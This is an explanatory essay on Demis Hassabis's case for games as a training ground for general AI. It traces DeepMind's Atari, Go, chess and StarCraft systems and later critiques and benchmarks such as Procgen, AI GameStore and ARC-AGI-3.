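# Demis Hassabis's case for games as the training ground for artificial general intelligence

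## What Hassabis claims about games, and why

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of DeepMind, the London company that built the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Since the company started in 2010, he has argued that games are the best place to develop and test general learning algorithms, because a game supplies unlimited practice and a clear score. He was a child chess prodigy who designed video games professionally from the age of 16, ran game and simulation companies for a decade and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, according to O'Reilly's online edition of *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of its parent company, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership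 Overhaul* (2026).

The goal of the work is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview for the journal *Daedalus*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and says he has always defined it that way. His emphasis was a little different in a 2016 lecture at Oxford, where he described AGI as a single system, or set of algorithms, that handles a wide range of tasks without redesign and copes with the unexpected. The difference matters for games because a program that learns dozens of unrelated video games partly meets the 2016 description but is still very far from the 2026 one.

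DeepMind's main tool was reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent observes an environment and acts on it. In the video game Pong, the agent receives the picture on the screen, moves its bat up or down, and receives the next picture. It also receives a reward of +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when the ball gets past its own bat. If r_t is the reward at step t, the agent has to find a way of choosing actions that maximizes the expected total, r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T. Nobody labels the right move at any step, so the points are the only clue to which earlier movements helped.

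### The Strachey Lecture

Hassabis made the case most fully in the Strachey Lecture at Oxford on 24 February 2016, two weeks before AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. He said that reinforcement learning, if researchers could make it work perfectly, would be sufficient for human-level general intelligence, because animals already learn this way. Experiments on monkeys in the late 1990s had found that dopamine neurons carry out a form of it called temporal-difference learning, in which the learner corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. This is good evidence that brains use reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that nothing else is necessary, since evolution gives a brain some structure before it learns anything. Later in the lecture, Hassabis called reinforcement learning only "a vital component" and said that full intelligence would also require deep learning,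 memory and other advances.

Hassabis also argued for what he called grounded cognition, the idea that a true thinking machine needs a rich stream of sensory and motor data to anchor its thinking. People who accept this often build robots, because a robot can collect data from the real world. DeepMind chose virtual worlds instead. Hassabis called games the perfect platform for developing and testing AI algorithms, "if used correctly", and gave four advantages.

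- Researchers can generate as much training data as they like. This mattered a great deal when DeepMind was small and had little data of its own.
- Other people designed the games. Researchers who write their own tests tend, without noticing, to write ones that suit their algorithms, and Hassabis thought this had held the whole field back.
- Thousands of agents, perhaps millions, can run in parallel.
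- Most games have a score or an obvious goal, so a small improvement in an algorithm shows up as a number. With a goal as distant as AGI, he said, a laboratory needs nearer waypoints to check its direction.

Two of these are weaker than they look. Having outsiders design the games removes only part of the bias, since the researchers still pick which games to use. And a score helps only once an agent has begun to score. In a Stanford talk whose transcript McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's first agent kept losing 21–0 at Pong for what felt like six months, though he allowed that it may have been two months. During that time, slightly better and slightly worse versions got the same result, so the team could not tell from the score whether it was making progress.

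"If used correctly" refers to limiting the information the agent receives. A game program stores facts that no player can see directly, such as the ball's exact position and speed. Researchers could give these to the agent and would then see rapid progress, but Hassabis regarded that as a kind of cheating. He wanted DeepMind to treat the agent as a virtual robot that gets only what its sensors pick up. In Pong, the built-in opponent moves its bat using the game's record of where the ball is, while DeepMind's agent received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen.

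The rule fits Atari games and three-dimensional mazes well, but its relevance to Go is less clear. AlphaGo's neural networks took a description of the board as input, as Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo*, a blog post from the month before the lecture, and a list of stones and their positions is hardly a rich sensory stream. So the argument from grounding doesn't explain the choice of Go, DeepMind's most famous game. The lecture gives a separate reason for that choice. The Atari agents mostly reacted to what was on the screen, with little long-term planning, and Go would force DeepMind to combine pattern recognition with looking ahead.

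Hassabis contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not play even noughts and crosses unless its programmers started again from scratch. Hassabis, then a student at Cambridge, was more impressed by Kasparov, who could compete with the machine and also speak several languages and drive a car. DeepMind therefore required one system to learn all the Atari games with the same settings.

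The comparison is slightly unfair to Deep Blue, though, because the AlphaGo of 2016 could not play noughts and crosses either. Its networks took Go positions as input and produced Go moves. The difference is that engineers could use AlphaGo's learning procedure to train a new system on another game, whereas Deep Blue's hand-written chess rules were useless outside chess.

### From "perfect platform" to "early days"

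In the January 2016 post, Hassabis wrote that games "are the perfect platform for developing and testing AI algorithms quickly and efficiently". He hoped that DeepMind could one day extend its general-purpose methods to problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. By 2018 he gave games a more modest role. "Games are just our training domain," he said in *Architects of Intelligence*, adding that the point was to build general algorithms for real-world problems.

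Hassabis later described the role of games in the past tense. A slide from his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, reads "Initially we used games as the perfect proving ground for AI". At Stanford in June 2026, in the transcript from McDowell, he again spoke of a perfect proving ground and placed it "in the early days of DeepMind". A proving ground, where engineers test what they have built, is also somewhat narrower than a platform for development.

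Hassabis still sees a role for games. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced in 2026 that Game Arena, a public competition that tests general-purpose AI models by having them play one another, would add poker and the social deduction game Werewolf to chess. In an endorsement carried by DEV Community, Hassabis called the enlarged set "new objective measures of a wide range of real-world skills", among them planning and communication. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), writing for Google DeepMind that August, went further and said games were "still at the heart of what we do", although they were announcing a partnership with game developers and had every reason to say so.

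Recorded video now supplies at least some of the grounding that, in Hassabis's 2016 argument, an agent was supposed to get by acting in the virtual world of a game. In the *Daedalus* interview with Manyika, he says that video models such as Google's Veo 3 have learned a kind of intuitive physics, including how liquids flow and how shadows fall, from training on a few billion videos. He also has no doubt that foundation models, the large general models that companies train on text, images and other data, will form the backbone of any AGI.

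### Three conditions, and how Go meets them

Hassabis's later statements add a test, missing from the Oxford lecture, for which problems suit these methods. His Nobel slides list three conditions: a massive combinatorial search space, meaning more combinations than any computer could check one by one; a clear objective function, the number that a system tries to make as large or as small as possible; and plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, preferably both. When a problem meets these conditions, a system can learn a model of the space and use it to guide a search towards the best solution.

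Go has about 10^170 possible positions. According to figures in the Strachey Lecture, a player has about 20 possible moves in an average chess position and about 200 in Go. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering 20^6, or 64 million, sequences in chess and 200^6, or 64 trillion, in Go. AlphaGo avoided searching them all by learning which moves were plausible. If it considers only four moves at each turn, the 64 trillion sequences shrink to 4,096.

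The objective is to win, but the rules determine the winner only at the end of the game. Halfway through a chess game, adding up the value of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go every stone is worth the same, and programmers had thought it impossible to write a formula for judging an unfinished game. The third condition helped solve this problem. Hassabis explained that DeepMind had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a network to predict the eventual winner from that position.

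Go could supply those games because it can be simulated perfectly. Hassabis says the game has two rules, one for capturing stones and one against repeating a position, and a program that follows the rules is playing real Go. AlphaGo also had human data, which Hassabis puts at 30 million moves from expert games. Few problems outside games have an error-free simulator, and this is probably the main way Go makes the method look better than it would elsewhere.

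By Hassabis's own account, some of what AGI must do lies outside the class of problems that meet his three conditions for expecting success. He told Manyika that one test for AGI would be to train a system on knowledge up to 1910 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another would be whether it could invent a game as elegant as Go. Nobody has an objective function for elegance or for asking the right question in physics, and he calls asking the right question the hardest part of science.

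### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that games are a "training ground" for AGI can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

- **Games measure progress.** A better score in a suitable game is a sign of a better algorithm or a more capable system.
- **Games produce reusable methods.** People take an algorithm that they developed on a game and use it to train a new system for a different problem. This is transfer of method. The new system need never have played anything.
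- **Playing games makes an agent generally capable.** What a trained system has learned in one game helps that same system with other tasks. This is transfer of skill.

Hassabis says clearly that games measure progress. This was the fourth advantage of games he listed in 2016 and the only reason he gave for endorsing Game Arena in 2026. He is equally clear that games are a way to develop reusable methods. He made this point in the AlphaGo post, in *Architects of Intelligence*, and at Stanford, where he called reaching champion level at Go "an aside" compared with finding an approach that might generalise to other domains (McDowell).

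Hassabis's statements offer much less support for the claim that play itself makes an agent generally capable. The closest is the opening of the Strachey Lecture. If reinforcement learning is sufficient for general intelligence, and virtual worlds can ground it, then an agent in a rich enough virtual world ought to become generally intelligent. Hassabis did say that DeepMind's next step, after agents that found their way around 3D mazes, was a kind of rat-level intelligence. More recently, in a profile by Fast Company Middle East, he called a game "a microcosm of something important in real life" which a player can practise many times. At Stanford he applied the point about safe, repeated practice to AI systems as well as people. He does not claim in any of these statements that a trained game-player will carry its skill elsewhere. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) lists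 the ingredients he expects to be critical for AGI: the world models of Google's Gemini, specialised tools, and AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, but not the trained AlphaGo itself.

This affects what evidence can count against him. If an Atari agent fails when someone slightly alters its game, that damages the claim about generally capable agents, which he has hardly made, but not the claim about methods. The failure would still be awkward for him, because in 2016 he complained that ordinary AI fails catastrophically as soon as something happens that its programmers had not foreseen.

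## Results inside the games, from Atari to StarCraft II

### DQN and the Atari games

DeepMind first had to show that one learning algorithm could master several games with little in common except a screen and a score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) did this for seven games on the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A 2015 study in *Nature* tested a system called the deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 games.

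DQN is a neural network that takes in the last few screen images and outputs one number for each possible joystick action. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest number.

At first the estimates are worthless. The agent improves them by comparing each one with what happens a step later:

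Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old value is 2.0, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99, the best next value is 3.0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next value is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the old estimate was 1.97 too low. Adding a tenth of that difference raises the estimate to 2.197. Over many repetitions, the value of scoring a point spreads back to the moves that led to it.

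A small game would need only a table of these values. Atari has too many possible screens for a table, so DQN adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the target, and similar screens get similar values. But consecutive frames are almost identical, so a network that learned from them in order would fit the last few seconds of play and could lose what it had learned before. To prevent this, DQN uses experience replay, storing each step in a memory and training on random samples from it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off.

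The researchers put all the games on one scale, 100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score), so that random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and scored above 75% on 29. Its scores ranged from 0% on Montezuma's Revenge to over 2,500% on Video Pinball.

In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a rolling skull before earning a single point. DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button, and random presses almost never produce that sequence. Without a reward, the update rule has nothing to spread back to earlier moves. This is a worse form of the problem behind the 21–0 defeats at Pong. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, improved results substantially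 by starting practice from saved points in human games, so people in effect did the exploring that the algorithm could not.

DeepMind used the same network design, algorithm and settings for all 49 games, which is the generality Hassabis had asked for. But it trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so nothing learned from Breakout carried over to Pong.

### AlphaGo and Move 37

A whole game of Go is far too long to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts its length at about 150 moves, which gives about 10^90 sequences even with only four plausible moves at each turn. AlphaGo therefore used a policy network to narrow the search to likely moves, and a value network to estimate who would win from a position, so that it didn't have to search to the end of the game.

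DeepMind trained the networks in three stages.

1. **Imitation.** The policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players on an online Go server. It chose the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not met before. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day it won more than 80% of games against the network that only imitated.
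3. **Evaluation.** The value network trained on a single position from each self-play game. When the researchers had used whole human games instead, the network memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the lines already tried through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus steers the search toward likely moves first, but it shrinks each time a move is tried, so the search also explores other moves. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. When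 the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

The search contributed a great deal. The policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the full single-machine program reached 2,890. A gap of 230 points means the stronger player should win about 79% of games. Human games still mattered after the self-play stage. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network guided the search better than its stronger self-play copy, presumably because humans consider a wider range of good moves. The networks also received some hand-made Go features, such as whether a move would win a "ladder", a common capturing sequence.

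AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

The best-known moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Hassabis wrote ten years later that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves on, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Under the search rule, a move that people rarely play starts with a small bonus, so it can become the most visited move only if its evaluations turn out well. Move 37 is therefore a good sign that search and self-play could lead the program to choose moves it would not have chosen by imitating people. But it is a single move, and experts reassessed it after they knew the result. A program that never studied human games is a better test of whether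 self-play can go beyond human knowledge.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play. The program received only the rules and the positions of the stones. A single network gave both a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the program as "its own teacher".

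Training works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does without it. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records each move's share of the visits, π. Training then adjusts p toward π and v toward the game's final result, z. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, kept this loop and extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give its loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

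l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result, with z equal to +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages very large network weights θ, which helps prevent the network from merely memorising its games.

In a position with only two moves, the network might give each move 50% and predict a result of 0.2. The search then prefers the first move by 80% to 20%, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. If training moves the network to 80% and 20%, the second term falls to 0.50, the lowest it can be for that search result. Because the search supplies the target percentages, nobody has to tell the program which move a good player would have chosen.

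After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. This comparison is stronger evidence for self-teaching than the 100–0 score, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than its predecessor.

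AlphaGo Zero still needed a perfect simulator of Go to search ahead. After a longer training run of 40 days, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without search, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaZero was the harder test of generality. Go suits this kind of network because its rules are the same all over the board and in every orientation. Chess suits it less, since pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. DeepMind removed the tricks that relied on Go's symmetry and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that it scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the usual number of legal moves in each game. As with DQN, it trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each.

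| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training and Elmo's after less than two, but DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. Four hours on that many chips amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. This excludes the 64 newer chips that trained the network.

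Chess programmers also complained about the chess match, because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for each move. The journal version, which *Science* published in 2018, largely addressed the complaint with a new 1,000-game match under tournament time controls, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game-playing program could be both general and strong. Hassabis goes further and writes that it taught itself to master any two-player game of perfect information, where nothing is hidden from either player. The published evidence covers three such games, all with exact rules that the program could use in its search.

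DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to play games without being given their rules. It built its own model of how its moves would affect rewards and future decisions, and used that model to search ahead. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

### AlphaStar and the return of human data

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. It lacks most of the features that made Go convenient for AI research. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game.

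The first obstacle was exploration, as in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the long series of steps needed to build an air force and use it well. DeepMind therefore began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitating these games alone put the agent above 84% of human players. Later reinforcement learning penalized AlphaStar for straying too far from the imitation agent and, in some games, gave it extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

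In a smaller experiment, on one map and with one of the game's three playable races, the agent rated 1,540 with every use of human data and 149 without any. The game's own "very easy" computer opponent rated 418.

Ordinary self-play caused a second problem. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so an agent that always trains against its latest self may cycle through the same strategies without improving. DeepMind replaced the single opponent with a league that eventually held almost 900 saved players. The main agents tried to beat every player in the league, while others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

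The main agents met their hardest opponents most often. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to 1 − x, where x is the agent's chance of beating it. An opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one that it beats 40% of the time gets 0.6, so the agent meets the second opponent six times as often.

Training took 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each of 12 learning agents. DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It won 61 of its last 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the three races. Its ratings were above those of 99.8% of ranked players. Anonymity made the ranking fairer, but it also prevented opponents from studying AlphaStar and preparing for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people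 could exploit the agent over repeated games.

#### The dispute over speed and the camera

In December 2018 an earlier version had won all ten games of two matches against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. When DeepMind showed the games the following month, many players objected that they were unfair. A human has to move a camera around the map to see events in detail, but this version of AlphaStar did not, and it could act in very fast, precise bursts. The objection became stronger when a prototype that had to use a camera lost another game to Komincz.

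DeepMind changed the conditions for the Battle.net games. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). It also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between receiving an image of the game and acting. Playing as Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, somewhat more than human players' 165, but its peak was 587, compared with 1,814 for humans.

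These changes answer the complaint about speed fairly well. In the smaller experiments, doubling the action limit or removing it lowered AlphaStar's rating, possibly because the agent then practiced fine control of units instead of strategy. The camera was a handicap and cut an imitation agent's win rate against the strongest built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select units anywhere on the map and choose targets outside the camera view more accurately than a person. It also received a list of visible units and their attributes directly from the game, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's 2016 rule that an agent should work from raw sensory input. Wünsch said the new conditions felt "very fair". He was well placed to judge, but he was also on the AlphaStar team and an author of its paper.

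### One method, many separate players

These results support Hassabis's argument that games make progress measurable, at least within a single game. AlphaGo's rating rose from 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui to 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, in about two years. DeepMind could use the ratings to see which changes helped. But no common scale connects a Go rating to a StarCraft rating, let alone to progress towards AGI.

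These results also support the claim that games produce general algorithms. AlphaZero is the clearest case because DeepMind changed so little between games. AlphaStar is weaker evidence. Its learning methods are general, but Vinyals and colleagues say they needed knowledge of StarCraft to decide which features of a human strategy the agent should follow. They also say imitation works only where plenty of human examples exist.

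The use of human data did not decline steadily, either. DQN used none, AlphaGo relied on it, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped it, and AlphaStar needed it again. AlphaStar probably needed it because StarCraft hides information and requires long sequences of actions before a new strategy succeeds. In Go, even random play soon produces a finished game with a winner, and the program can search ahead using exact rules. Most problems outside games are probably more like StarCraft in these respects, so AlphaZero's success without human data may be the exception.

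These results could not have shown that a single agent had general ability, because DeepMind trained a new network for each Atari game, each board game and even each StarCraft race. Wünsch, by contrast, played his 2018 match with a race he did not usually play.

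## Experiments with changed and unfamiliar games

DeepMind's systems earned their scores after enormous amounts of practice at the same games. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought such scores were poor evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that skill depends on what a system already knows, how much it has practised and how well it learns. With unlimited training data, experimenters can produce as much skill as they like, so the final score no longer shows how well the system learns.

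Chollet argued that people find game scores convincing because they reason from the human case. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other skills. A program may play well without having that general ability. Chollet concluded that skill at a task doesn't prove intelligence unless the task is to learn many different skills. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and wanted tests to measure that.

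This turns the first of Hassabis's four advantages, unlimited practice, into an objection. A person who played one game an hour, without sleeping, would need about 560 years to match AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games. The program's victories after that much practice don't show how well its algorithm would play after a thousand games.

The objection mainly weakens the claim that games measure progress, and researchers can partly fix the measure by giving every algorithm the same amount of practice. It weakens the claim that games produce reusable methods much less, because a method that needs a lot of data can still get enough practice on another problem if engineers have a good simulator for it.

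### New levels and a strange opponent

In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether agents learn a game or only the levels they train on. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels, so the researchers could train an agent on a fixed set of levels and then test it on others with the same rules and style of graphics. DeepMind's Atari results could not show whether agents had learned only their training levels, because each agent was tested on the game it had trained on.

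Agents trained on a small set of Procgen levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. They typically had to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to cope with new ones, and on as many as 10,000 before they did equally well on both. The same algorithm did generalise once it had trained on enough varied levels, and a game can generate unlimited levels. This supports Hassabis's case, but only partly, because a new level is a small change to a familiar game.

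In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues changed the opponent rather than the game. Their target was KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly through self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is stronger than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program purely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level.

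The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring, then surrounding that ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

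Very few such positions had probably come up in KataGo's training, because it played against copies of itself, which would rarely create them. Self-play can generate unlimited games, but only of the kinds that the players tend to produce. A human professional would probably see the trap after falling into it once or twice, whereas a frozen network can't learn during a match.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Go should have been an easy place to fix the problem, since its rules are exact and extra practice games are simple to generate.

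### Togelius's case, and the AI GameStore

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued more broadly that each of the main AI approaches has its own difficulty with unfamiliar games, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*.

- Reinforcement learning produces specialists. A change of colours, or of positions on the screen, can make a trained agent useless.
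- Programs that plan ahead are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not offer.
- Large language models do badly at games they have not met. Their successes at famous games often depend on software that people wrote for that one game, to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out moves.

Scientific American similarly calls AlphaZero brittle because a game other than the three it was trained on would leave it "completely flummoxed". This is true of each trained network, but the training procedure is not limited to those three games.

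Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test, in which one system would have to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store after no more playing time than a human needs. They wrote that nobody was close to this or even seriously trying, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. According to the same article, an agent that uses curiosity-driven reinforcement learning may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually work out a new game in under ten hours. The comparison is loose, because finishing a game is different from working out how to play it.

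Both critics see a use for games in AI research. Togelius's *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) called video games in general the best testbed for AI, and described a competition in which programs play several games that their designers have not seen. Chollet, who thanked Togelius for comments on his 2019 paper, later helped create a set of games as an AI test. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) credits Chollet with recognizing early that games were inadequate for bringing about AGI, but his later work suggests a narrower complaint. Like Togelius, he objects to training a system on one game and then testing it on the same game.

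*GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius worked on, converted more than 100 small games into text so that language models could play them. It found that the models made spatial mistakes and followed rules inconsistently. In an interview for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of language models, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to the test on popular games in *AI GAMESTORE*. They chose 100 games that a player can learn within minutes, drawing on App Store charts from 15 countries and independent games on Steam. A language model wrote simplified versions, and the researchers played each one and told the model what to fix. Rebuilding the games avoided copyright problems and made it less likely that a model had seen the exact game in training.

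Each of 106 people played ten of the 100 games for two minutes each. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played all 100. The models were too slow for real-time play, so each game paused after every second while the model chose its next actions. The models could also keep notes. The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median human score in each game was 100.

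That average is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 20 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 7, although its ordinary average would be about 13. The real results were roughly similar, with the models scoring below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and between 10% and 30% on most of the rest. Slow reactions explain little of the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They had most trouble with games that demand memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

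All seven models came out in 2025, so the 8.5 figure describes AI at the start of 2026. Two minutes is also very little time, so the test measures how well a player copes at first rather than how much they improve over ten or twenty hours.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the jump in September 2026

Chollet's games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but receives no instructions, not even about what counts as winning.

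The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects, so that knowledge of other games would help as little as possible. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The score follows Chollet's definition of intelligence. A model that takes more actions than the human baseline on a level scores (h / a)², where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the model's. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%, so a model that tries everything until something works gets almost no credit.

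Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one, and an average person might well fail at several.

The first models tested on the games failed almost completely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch in March 2026, 0.50%, and the later GPT-5.5 got 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By early September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on 55 of the private games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects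 a model to a game and controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

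The headline goes too far, though. ARC Prize describes OpenAI's harness as giving the model a better memory but no strategies for the games. The human testers could also remember their earlier reasoning, so this is arguably the fairer comparison with people. Harnesses that contain strategies produce quite different results. With one from Duke, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

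With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

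The result answers much of Chollet's objection, since Astra had not practised these games. But the score counts only the actions a model takes in a game, not what it learned in training. The foundation suspects that leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on many tasks resembling its first two benchmarks. It made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to reduce the value of such training.

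### What the new models have overtaken

At least in small turn-based puzzles, a language model facing a game it has not seen no longer meets the "almost certain failure" that Togelius and colleagues described. Their argument about planning has also lost some force, because planning requires a simulator and Astra built its own from observation in a further ARC Prize test that let it run code. It wrote tools for each game, including search algorithms and models of the rules. In one maze game it began with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen.

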